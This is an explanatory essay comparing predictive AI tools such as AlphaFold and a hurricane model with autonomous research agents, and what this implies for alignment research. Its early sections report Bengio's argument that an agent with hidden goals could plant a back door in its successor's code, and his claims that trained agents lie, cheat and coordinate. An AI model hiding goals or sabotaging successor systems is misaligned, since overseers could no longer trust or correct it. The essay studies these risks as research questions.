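# Autonomous research agents and predictive tools in science: their records compared, and what they imply for alignment research

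## Two ways of using AI in research, and how to judge them

Scientists use AI in two ways. In the first, a researcher asks a specialized system a question and uses the answer to continue the research. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, is the best-known example. In the second, a person gives a system a goal and the system does much of the research. It reads the literature, forms a hypothesis, runs experiments and writes up the results. The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI, works this way.

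A *predictive tool* is an AI system that answers a fixed kind of question, while people choose the questions and use the answers. A *research agent* is an AI system that carries out a series of research steps itself. You can tell which one a project is using by who picks the problem, who acts, and who judges the result. People do all three when they use a predictive tool, but a research agent in its purest form needs only a broad goal from people and does the rest itself, including judging the result.

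Suppose a university group wants a new drug target for lung fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. (A drug target is a molecule, usually a protein, that a drug could block or activate.) The group's biologists have a list of forty proteins that are unusually abundant in scarred tissue. They use a predictive tool to estimate, for each protein, the probability that blocking it would slow scarring in a dish of lung cells. They rule out two of the top candidates because the heart needs them, test five others in cells, and find that one works. The tool's probabilities for the other four were too high, and the group knows this within a month because it tested every prediction it relied on.

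The same group could instead use a research agent. Somebody types in the goal and gives the agent access to some databases and a budget at a contract laboratory. The agent searches the literature, chooses its own list of proteins, writes code to analyse published patient data, orders the cell experiments, discards two plates as contaminated, and delivers a twelve-page manuscript naming one protein. That protein may be the right one. But if the agent misread a column of the patient data on the first day, every later step depends on that mistake, and if the two plates were fine, nobody was there to stop the agent from discarding them. The group has saved weeks of work, but somebody still has to check the manuscript.

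Many real systems fall between predictive tools and autonomous agents. Some propose hypotheses and leave the experiments to people. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment, robots run it and the result guides the next choice, but people set the goal and may well judge the outcome. The two labels also describe how software is used more than the software itself, since the same language model can answer a single question for a chemist or run a whole chemistry project.

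### Two plans for alignment research

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Many people in the field want AI to help, but they disagree about which kind of help to accept. One plan is to hand the research to agents, as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers already demonstrate. This is attractive because agents can work in parallel and around the clock.

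The main alternative comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system they call Scientist AI, which would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals. It has two parts. A *world model* generates theories about what causes what, and weighs each theory by how well it fits the data and how short it is. An *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. In symbols, with D for the data, T for a theory, X for the question and its context, and Y for the answer:

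P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D), summing over all theories T

For one of the forty proteins, the world model might assign a 70% probability to the theory that the protein drives scarring and 30% to the theory that it is a harmless by-product. Blocking the protein has a 90% chance of slowing the scarring if the first theory is true, and a 10% chance if the second is. The inference machine should then answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, which reflects the uncertainty about which theory is true. In practice nobody can sum over every theory, so a neural network would approximate the result.

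Bengio and colleagues break agency into intelligence, affordances (what a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They hold that dangerous agency needs all three. Scientist AI would be non-agentic because it would have intelligence but no goals, and could only report probabilities. Its designers would also train it to treat "someone wrote that X" and "X is true" as different statements, so that it explains what people say instead of imitating them.

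They foresee three uses. Scientist AI would help human scientists work faster. It would serve as a guardrail, estimating the harm that an AI agent's proposed action could do and blocking the action if the risk is too high. It would also help with building smarter AI safely. They call using agents for this "particularly dangerous" because an agent with its own goals could slip a back door into its successor's code, and people might not be able to find it.

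That argument depends on an agent having acquired goals nobody chose and hiding them well enough to survive testing. In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces such goals to the way companies train their models. The models first imitate text by people who were themselves pursuing goals, and then go through trial-and-error training that rewards them for completing tasks and pleasing raters. He thinks the resulting misbehaviour could grow more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change how they train. But in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice and runs a podcast, he granted that nobody can guarantee that the companies' current approach will fail. He considers even a 1% chance of disaster too high, and he asked the companies, "Please don't use an untrusted AI system to design the next generation."

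An agent with no hidden goal can still produce long, persuasive work that is wrong, and alignment researchers who relied on it would be in trouble. The record of AI in science is relevant to this more ordinary danger, but it can't settle whether an agent would sabotage its successor.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised an old objection to the predictor plan with Bengio, that a system limited to answering questions can't run experiments and so may never learn as much as one that acts. The 2025 proposal already contained part of the reply. A system that holds several theories at once can also estimate which experiment would best tell them apart, and people can then run it. In the fibrosis case, it would favour an experiment whose result depends strongly on whether the protein drives scarring. Bengio and colleagues cite protein-structure prediction as evidence that science can advance without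 agents. This is only a partial precedent, because AlphaFold answers one narrow kind of question, while Scientist AI is supposed to answer any question that can be put into words, and to suggest theories and experiments as well. People would still pick the problem, run the experiments and judge the results, so Scientist AI belongs with the predictive tools, though near the border with agents.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that after the guardrail his group plans an *agentic* Scientist AI. It would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal without breaking a safety goal, and act on those estimates. He thinks the mathematics behind the predictor's safety will extend to this agent. So the two plans now differ less on whether agents should ever do research than on what people should be able to prove about an agent before it does.

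In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues proved in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among all possible predictors, and that training would not favour them because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The result covers hidden goals in the predictor itself, but not misuse, agents that use the predictor as a component, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Honest mistakes are most of what goes wrong for a scientist. The paper also gives requirements for the data processing that separates claims from facts, but no finished algorithm.

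LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists AI safety among the fields where the group expects its system, Scientist AI, to speed up research. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. The system was still being built that November, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian article on the project, so it has no track record. Evidence of how a predictor would do as a research assistant has to come from the narrower predictors that scientists already use.

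### Four measures

Comparing a protein predictor with a system that writes papers requires measures that apply to both. Four will do.

One way to judge either use of AI is by **the share of its claims that survived an outside check**. An outside check is a test that the result's producer does not control, such as a blind trial, an assay in someone else's laboratory, or a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof). A developer's own benchmark doesn't count, however careful the developer. The share should be calculated from all the claims produced, including unpublished ones. If a company runs its agent 500 times and publishes only the three best papers, all three may survive, but readers will have learned very little about the other 497 runs.

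Two systems with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage, depending on who finds the errors and how late. In the fibrosis example, the biologists found the tool's errors themselves within a month, after four failed experiments. If the agent's manuscript had been published with a misread column in it, the error might have surfaced two years later, when another laboratory failed to get the same result and a student had already built half a thesis on it.

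**A system should indicate how uncertain its answers are.** *Calibration* is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, about 90 should be right. Chance typically shifts the count by about three in either direction (the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3), so 87 is consistent with good calibration. A count of 70 means the system is badly overconfident, while 99 means it is underconfident and people are wasting effort on checks they don't need.

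A system is more useful if it marks the claims it is unsure of, because checking claims takes a lot of work. Suppose a system produces 1,000 claims and 100 of them are wrong. If it presents them all with equal confidence, somebody has to check all 1,000 to find the errors. If it marks 200 as doubtful and those include 90 of the errors, then checking the 200 leaves ten errors in the remaining 800, or a little over 1%.

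Calibration isn't enough. If one candidate protein in ten works, a tool that gives every candidate a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them. A system can also be calibrated about the wrong thing, a problem Bengio and colleagues raise about models that learn to predict text. If 80% of papers on a protein call it promising, 80% is an excellent estimate of the chance that the next paper will too, but not of the chance that the protein will work. Their design tries to avoid this by having the predictor estimate whether a claim is true rather than whether someone will make it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio added that the predictor would also report how reliable its probability is, so that people could set aside a question when the answer is unreliable.

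Another way to judge a system is whether scientists with no stake in it used its results in their own work or mostly wrote about the system. Use is weak evidence that the results are true, since scientists have relied on plenty of results that turned out to be wrong. It is better evidence that the results were worth having. Survival rates alone don't measure this, because a system that makes only safe, trivial claims could pass every outside check without advancing its field.

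### Limits of the evidence

Nobody has run an experiment that directly compares the two approaches. Such an experiment would randomly assign a few hundred research problems either to scientists with predictive tools or to research agents, and outsiders would grade the results without knowing which group produced them. The available evidence is instead a set of famous cases. Predictive tools usually become famous because they work, while a research agent can become famous because its developer announced a discovery or because someone debunked it. Ordinary successes and unpublicized failures of both kinds are missing, and it is hard to say which approach their absence favors.

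The age of a result also matters, because research agents run on language models that improve from month to month. An agent's failure in 2024 is better evidence about where research goes wrong than about what an agent can do in late 2026.

The most serious difficulty is that results are easier to check in some fields than in others. A proof checker can check a proof in minutes. Determining a protein's structure in a laboratory may take months, and confirming a drug target in patients can take years. Some questions in alignment have no agreed test, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so once it is more capable than its testers. Developers tend to build predictive tools where data are plentiful and right answers are known, because they need both to train the tools. Agents are used on messier problems. If the tools then have the better record, that is partly because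 of the fields they work in. The most informative cases are therefore the unusual ones, where an agent works in a field with quick, strict outside checks or a predictive tool works in a field where those checks are slow.

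## AlphaFold: protein structures predicted from sequence

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape is much harder. Solving a single structure takes months to years and costs $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Experimenters have solved the structures of about 130,000 distinct proteins since the 1970s, while sequence databases hold hundreds of millions of proteins.

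For half a century, biologists have wanted to compute a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Trying every possible shape would take too long. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes, and checking them all at 10^13 per second would take 10^34 seconds, when the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold2, which it unveiled in 2020 and released in 2021, on protein structures that experimenters had already solved. Those structures are in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive dating from the early 1970s. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit a structure there before they can publish a paper on it. By the time DeepMind needed training data, the archive covered around 100,000 different proteins in a common format. At Hill and Stein's price, solving those structures again would cost roughly $10 billion.

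### From sequence to coordinates

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that starts by taking a protein's sequence and searching databases of billions of sequences for related proteins in other organisms. It lines these up in a table, with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain.

The table contains clues about the protein's shape. Suppose positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein, and a large amino acid at 12 fits against a small one at 80. A mutation that puts a large one at 80 would spoil the fit, unless another mutation shrinks the one at 12. So across many species, the two columns tend to change together. This suggests the positions are close in space, although 67 amino acids separate them along the chain. The system can also use solved structures of related proteins as templates,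 but it does nearly as well without them.

AlphaFold2 then builds a second table, the *pair representation*, with a row and a column for every residue (an amino acid in its place in the chain). Each cell holds numbers describing how two residues relate, such as how far apart they probably are. The network's 48 blocks pass information back and forth between the two tables, and update each pair of residues using the triangles it forms with third residues. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. (An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) DeepMind designed these updates to push the network towards distances that could all belong to one three-dimensional structure.

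The *structure module* converts the tables into a three-dimensional structure. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece and starts with all the pieces at the same point, facing the same way. It then moves and turns them in several rounds. Because the module doesn't yet force neighbouring residues to stay joined, it can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. It also predicts the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's backbone. It outputs coordinates for every atom except hydrogen. The network feeds its results back in as input and repeats the process, which improves accuracy. A protein of 384 residues takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

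The DeepMind team trained the network on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by 30 April 2018. They then used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and real structures. This made the system considerably more accurate, but it worked only because the confidence scores were good enough to separate the better predictions from the worse ones.

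AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when its search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, while going beyond 100 adds little. Training also rewards the network for predicting the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. For most proteins, this is nearly the same as predicting the true shape, but the two can differ.

### How AlphaFold signals its own doubt

AlphaFold2 gives every residue in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, short for "predicted local distance difference test". The test compares a predicted structure with a real one. According to *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*, a 2025 review, it checks whether the prediction preserves the distances between a given atom and the atoms within 15 Å of it in the real structure. It averages the results over four tolerances (0.5,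 1, 2 and 4 Å).

Here is an invented example for a residue with only four neighbours:

| Neighbour | Real distance | Predicted distance | Difference | Tolerances met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 Å | 6.3 Å | 0.3 Å | 4 of 4 |
| B | 8.0 Å | 8.8 Å | 0.8 Å | 3 of 4 |
| C | 10.0 Å | 11.5 Å | 1.5 Å | 2 of 4 |
| D | 14.0 Å | 19.0 Å | 5.0 Å | 0 of 4 |

The residue meets 9 of 16 tolerances, so it scores 56 out of 100. Calculating this score requires the protein's real structure, which is often unknown. AlphaFold2 therefore includes a small extra network, trained on proteins with known structures, that produces an estimate of the score called the pLDDT.

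Jumper and colleagues checked the estimates against 10,795 protein chains whose structures came out after the training data ended. The best-fitting line was real score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17, so a chain with an average pLDDT of 90 would have a real score of about 88.6. The estimates are therefore very well calibrated on average, though individual chains scatter around the line, with a correlation of 0.76.

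EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT*, a training page from the European institute that hosts AlphaFold's public database, advises users to treat confidence scores above 90 as very high and scores below 50 as very low. A low score can mean that AlphaFold lacks information or that this stretch of the protein has no fixed shape, in which case the score is itself useful.

A separate score, the *predicted aligned error*, covers how the parts of a protein sit relative to each other. Many proteins consist of several *domains*, sections that each fold into a compact unit, and AlphaFold2 may predict two domains correctly but misplace them relative to each other. The predicted aligned error for residues X and Y estimates how far X would be from its true position if the predicted and real structures were aligned at Y. EMBL-EBI's *PAE* gives the example of a protein involved in detecting DNA damage. Its two domains appear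 side by side in the predicted structure, but the predicted aligned error between them is so high that their relative positions are essentially random. Someone who looked only at the structure might wrongly conclude that the domains interact.

The scores can also be high for the wrong reason. AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence that the protein 4E-BP2 contains a helix. In nature, 4E-BP2 takes that shape only while bound to a partner, and the bound structure was in the training data from the Protein Data Bank. The prediction is therefore a poor description of the protein on its own. EMBL-EBI calls such cases uncommon, but a user can't spot them from the pLDDT.

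### The blind trials

Protein structure predictions were subject to a strict independent test long before AlphaFold. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have collected structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Entrants receive only the sequences and typically have three weeks to submit predictions, which independent assessors compare with the real structures. This prevents entrants from tuning their systems to the answers or leaving out their failures. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers also choose proteins that are harder to predict than a typical new structure.

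CASP's main score, from 0 to 100, averages the percentages of residues predicted within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their real positions. Assessors had long treated 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. According to Hill and Stein, the winners' averages rarely passed 40 up to 2016. The first version of AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold2's median error along the backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next-best entry's was 2.8 Å. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who assessed the 2020 entries, called the result astonishing in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021).

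*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports on CASP16, the 2024 round of the contest, which had 110 research groups and 101 targets. Scores for single proteins barely changed from the previous round, probably because most predictions already agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. A few predictions were good enough for an assessor to suggest corrections to the experimental structures.

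The results were worse wherever the problem differed from the one AlphaFold2 had solved:

- **Groups of proteins.** Predictions of how proteins fit together improved enormously in 2022 and a little more in 2024, but they probably still fall short of experiment. Antibodies are especially hard. An antibody and its target have no shared evolutionary history, so the paired mutations that help elsewhere are missing. One group did impressively on these by combining AlphaFold with an older physics-based method, and still did poorly on three of eight targets.
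- **RNA.** Almost every prediction was poor unless a related structure was available as a template, and AI did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the likeliest reason is a shortage of training data. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024.
- **Proteins with several shapes.** Assessors counted partial successes on five of ten targets. Only one of those was a highly accurate prediction of a shape that nobody had seen before.
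- **Drug-like molecules.** AlphaFold3, the 2024 successor, placed about half of the molecules within 1 Å of their real positions, which is roughly what a chemist would want. Most of these were fairly easy cases, with known proteins and familiar chemical fragments.

Predictions of how *strongly* a molecule binds were much worse. Their rank correlation with the measured strengths was 0.42, which amounts to picking the stronger binder in a typical pair about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions did not improve when the organisers gave entrants the real structures of the bound molecules. So even a perfect structure predictor would leave a large part of drug design unsolved.

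CASP16 also tested how well entrants could pick the most accurate of about 8,000 candidate structures for each protein. Structures chosen using AlphaFold2's own confidence scores were about 0.02 points less accurate than the best candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those chosen by the best independent methods were about 0.05 points less accurate.

### Errors in confident predictions

CASP measures how close a prediction comes to a structure built from experimental data. A stricter test compares the prediction with the data. In X-ray crystallography, researchers pass X-rays through a crystal of the protein, work out a map of where the electrons are, and fit a model of the atoms into the map. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared 102 AlphaFold predictions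 with such maps. They made the maps without using the published models, and with help from AlphaFold predictions, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

The published models still fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions. Terwilliger and colleagues also measured how far each predicted residue lay from its place in the published structure:

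| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| *Same protein in two kinds of crystal* | *0.3 Å* | *5%* |

The last row is a baseline. Proteins flex, so even two good experiments on the same protein give slightly different structures. AlphaFold's most confident predictions were off by more than 2 Å about twice as often as two experiments differed by that much.

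A 10% rate of large errors among "very high confidence" residues sounds like overconfidence, but I would be careful with that reading.

The pLDDT estimates whether a residue sits correctly among its neighbours. Terwilliger and colleagues laid each whole prediction over the whole structure, so their table counts a well-folded domain in the wrong place as an error. The predicted aligned error should indicate this kind of error. Their error rates for side chains were generally consistent with DeepMind's published estimates. The scores are therefore fairly accurate, but "very high confidence" does not mean every atom is in the right place.

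A biologist comparing distantly related proteins can ignore an error of 1 Å, but a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket may not be able to. Between 7% and 20% of the side chains that AlphaFold placed with at least moderate confidence conflicted with the experimental data. The predictions were clearly wrong for 53 of 733 residues that the original papers had considered important enough to discuss by name, the same 7% rate as elsewhere.

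### What biologists did with the predictions

In July 2021, DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures online for free, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later, DeepMind's database held more than 200 million. The predictions added little for proteins that already had an experimental structure, but for the rest they were often the first detailed structures anyone had seen. Hill and Stein built their study on this difference, splitting 546,646 proteins from a curated database by whether an experimental structure existed before the release. About 8% had one.

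Hill and Stein then counted the papers on each protein from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers that reported structures. Solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each all along, so they compared growth rates. For example, if papers on solved proteins rose from 1,000 to 1,100 after the release and papers on unsolved ones rose from 100 to 134, the relative increase for unsolved proteins would be 1.34 / 1.10 = 1.22, or 22%. Hill and Stein estimated a relative increase of 16% to 25% over the years after the release, depending on how they counted papers about several proteins, and 35% to 40% by 2024.

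This shows an effect of AlphaFold only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. They did grow at the same rate before 2021, and by 2024 papers on previously unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on solved ones, which is consistent with AlphaFold causing the difference. The estimate shrinks to between 7% and 17% if a protein also counts as solved when a fairly distant relative had a structure. Because the estimate compares the two groups, it can't distinguish new research from research that moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones.

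One of the papers in the data came from the biochemist Andrea Pauli's group, which studies how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. The group knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure for a little-known sperm protein, Tmem81, led them to propose that Tmem81 joins two other proteins to form a complex that recognises Bouncer. Their later experiments supported the idea.

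Hill and Stein found no such rise in early drug research. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein and saw no significant shift towards those whose structures were previously unsolved. The estimates are imprecise, and drug companies keep many of these tests private, so they could have missed a modest increase. Hill and Stein suggest that a structure isn't enough to start a drug project, because researchers first need good evidence that the protein matters in a disease. In the lung fibrosis example, a predicted structure would help chemists design a molecule to block one of the forty proteins, but it wouldn't show which of them drives the scarring.

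### Why the experiments continued

Hill and Stein found that structural biologists deposited experimental structures at about the same rate after AlphaFold's release in July 2021 as before. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the study period used data collected after the release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. Leading journals also kept publishing experimental structures.

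Part of the reason may be habit. Hill and Stein point out that scientists with secure jobs and rare skills may keep using those skills after the results have lost some of their value. But experiments also answer questions that AlphaFold2 doesn't, such as what shape a protein takes when it is bound to a particular drug or at a particular acidity.

The predictions also made the experiments easier. An X-ray pattern records the strength of the scattered waves but not their *phases* (how their peaks line up), which are needed to compute the electron map. The usual solution, *molecular replacement*, takes approximate phases from a similar structure. Before 2021, that structure had to come from a similar protein that somebody had already solved, so the method worked worst on the most novel proteins. Now a predicted structure can be used instead. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which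 this worked after every template from the Protein Data Bank had failed.

According to the archive, crystallographers before AlphaFold used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a solved relative than for proteins with one. By early 2024 the gap was under ten points. When crystallographers used the method on a protein without a solved relative and reported their starting structure, it was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

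When researchers start from a prediction, its mistakes can end up in the finished structure. They can guard against this by checking the model against the X-ray data, which a wrong model fits badly. Software described in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* alternates between predicting the structure and rebuilding it to fit the data. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, looked for signs of lower quality across the archive. Structures from papers that cite AlphaFold fit their data less well on average, but researchers had also built them from blurrier data. The difference disappeared among structures with equally sharp data.

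*AI in Science*, an Innovation Growth Lab report by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), found that researchers who build on AlphaFold2 submit experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than a baseline of other structural biologists. This doesn't necessarily contradict the flat count of experiments, because the report measures association, and people who adopt a new tool are rarely typical. Hill and Stein cite a 2026 study by Yu, which found that the most productive structural biologists were also the most likely to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this problem, but matching can't remove differences that don't appear in those records.

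Even if AlphaFold caused the whole difference, the field's total output might barely change. Sun and colleagues found that papers citing AlphaFold accounted for 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024. If the researchers who cited AlphaFold produced 47% more than they otherwise would have, the field's output would be only about 7% higher, which is easy to miss in noisy data.

Experimenters' choice of proteins has changed more than their output. Sun and colleagues classed a structure as novel if nobody had previously deposited one for a closely similar protein. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the level projected from the earlier trend. The change was concentrated among proteins for which AlphaFold2 gives confident predictions and was largely absent where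 its confidence is low. This is what we would expect if researchers were using the confidence scores to decide which unfamiliar proteins were worth studying.

This goes against a common worry that AI tools trained on old data will draw researchers towards well-studied topics. Sun and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on where a tool adds the most information, and AlphaFold2 adds the most where no similar structure exists. They don't claim a clean causal estimate, because laboratories were reopening after the COVID-19 pandemic and other AI models for proteins appeared in the same years. Neither would easily explain why the change followed AlphaFold's confidence scores so closely.

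In the summer of 2026, news came out that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024, had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. Others had moved to different Google projects or to Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group had pioneered some of the methods that led to AlphaFold, asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said that DeepMind had picked a problem where it could tell clearly whether it had succeeded. He said that problems remain, including how proteins change shape and bind. He doubted that the break-up would slow work on them, since the database is still online and other groups have built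 their own versions of the software.

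## Other predictive tools: hurricane forecasts, crystal predictions and data leakage

AlphaFold had advantages that many predictive tools lack: decades of shared data, a single kind of question, and blind trials that were already running. Hurricane forecasting has the same advantages, and Google DeepMind's model has done very well at it. The company's crystal predictions have been harder to judge because chemists have tried to make so few of the predicted crystals. In dozens of other fields, researchers have published models that were much less accurate than reported.

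### Hurricane forecasts

A hurricane forecast has two main parts, the *track* (where the storm's centre will go) and the *intensity* (how strong its winds will be). Large air currents steer the storm, while small-scale processes around its core set its strength. Forecasters have therefore relied on coarse global models for the track and detailed regional models for the intensity. Both kinds of model traditionally solve the physical equations that govern the atmosphere.

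DeepMind's model instead learns from past weather. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. The model starts from the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state a little later, and repeats this step to forecast up to 15 days ahead. It predicts each storm's track, intensity and wind extent at the same time.

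Small errors in the starting data grow quickly, so the model produces a set of different forecasts, called an *ensemble*. If 300 of 1,000 forecasts predict hurricane-force winds in a town, the estimated probability is 30%. The model made 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. Each forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips.

In the company's own tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as other leading models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center provides a stricter test. Every six hours during a storm, its forecasters publish forecasts for up to five days ahead. After the season, they reconstruct each storm's path and strength, and score both their own forecasts and the models' against this "best track".

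Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain the scoring. The track error is the distance between the predicted and actual centres. Some seasons are easier than others, so the Center also calculates *skill*, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline uses only the storm's recent behaviour and how past storms behaved. For two-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025, the baseline had an average error of 190.6 nautical miles and the official forecasts had an average error of 53.4, so the official forecasts' skill was 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72%.

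When the Center compares models, it uses only the occasions on which all of them had a forecast, so no model can gain by skipping the difficult ones. These were the average track errors in 2025, in nautical miles (1.85 km each):

| Days ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
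| 3 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's model did better in most of these comparisons. In the Atlantic, the main American physics-based model's five-day forecasts were off by an average of 362.3 nautical miles, more than twice the error of DeepMind's. On intensity, DeepMind's model was about as accurate as the official forecasts in the Atlantic, but the official forecasts were better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

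The five-day averages come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts. Many of these were issued six hours apart for the same storm, so their errors tend to be similar. The official forecasts' small lead at five days in the Atlantic could easily be due to chance.

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that in a second season, as of 6 September 2026, the model's track forecasts were beating the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. The model matched the official forecasts on intensity, but a blend that corrects several models for their past biases did best. The 2026 evidence comes mostly from the Pacific, because the Atlantic had only one hurricane all year (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*).

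That hurricane, Isaias, hit the Florida Panhandle in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's had the right stretch of coast from the start.

The scorers have some ties to the model. Cangialosi and Martinez co-wrote DeepMind's paper on it, as did James Franklin, the retired Hurricane Center official who supplied Lowry's figures. I don't think this matters much, because the scoring rules predate the model and leave little room for opinion about where a hurricane went.

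### What the forecasters still do

The Center's forecasters began using AI models in 2025 and could consult DeepMind's forecasts, so the official forecasts don't show what people can do without AI. On average, people who could see and change the model's track forecast made it slightly worse.

Forecasters had reasons not to copy DeepMind's model. It was new in 2025, and nobody knew how it would behave in an unusual storm. Forecasters also value consistency, because models can swing back and forth from one run to the next, and a county can't start and stop an evacuation every six hours. Lowry writes that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors, but its early forecasts changed far more between runs than the official ones did.

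The forecasters also predict *rapid intensification*, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. From 2023 to 2025 they caught more of these than the models they were compared with. DeepMind's model was only available for part of the 2025 season, so this comparison can't show whether forecasters still have an advantage over it.

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, is a good example of the two working together. The currents steering it were weak, and the models' forecasts differed widely. Four days before landfall, the Center predicted a major hurricane over western Jamaica, and the predicted position was off by only 11 nautical miles, according to slides from NOAA, the Center's parent agency. DeepMind's track forecasts were as good as the official ones or slightly better. Google DeepMind credits its model with helping the Center predict the landfall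 and the rapid strengthening before it. People still issue the warnings. The Center now ranks the model among its best tools, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

Outside researchers are also building on the model. In *TC-Next*, Wang and Chen (2026) fed the model's general weather predictions into their own system. For western Pacific storms in 2025, that system predicted intensity up to a day ahead more accurately than DeepMind's storm forecasts did.

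The official scores use the average of DeepMind's ensemble, so they test its accuracy but not its probabilities. Those probabilities matter because the Center's forecast cone doesn't reflect how predictable a particular storm is. The Center sizes the cone so that two-thirds of its track errors over the past five years would fall inside, which gives every Atlantic storm in 2026 the same 200-nautical-mile radius at five days. An ensemble can be narrow for a predictable storm and wide for an erratic one, but people need to know that its spread is well calibrated before they rely on it.

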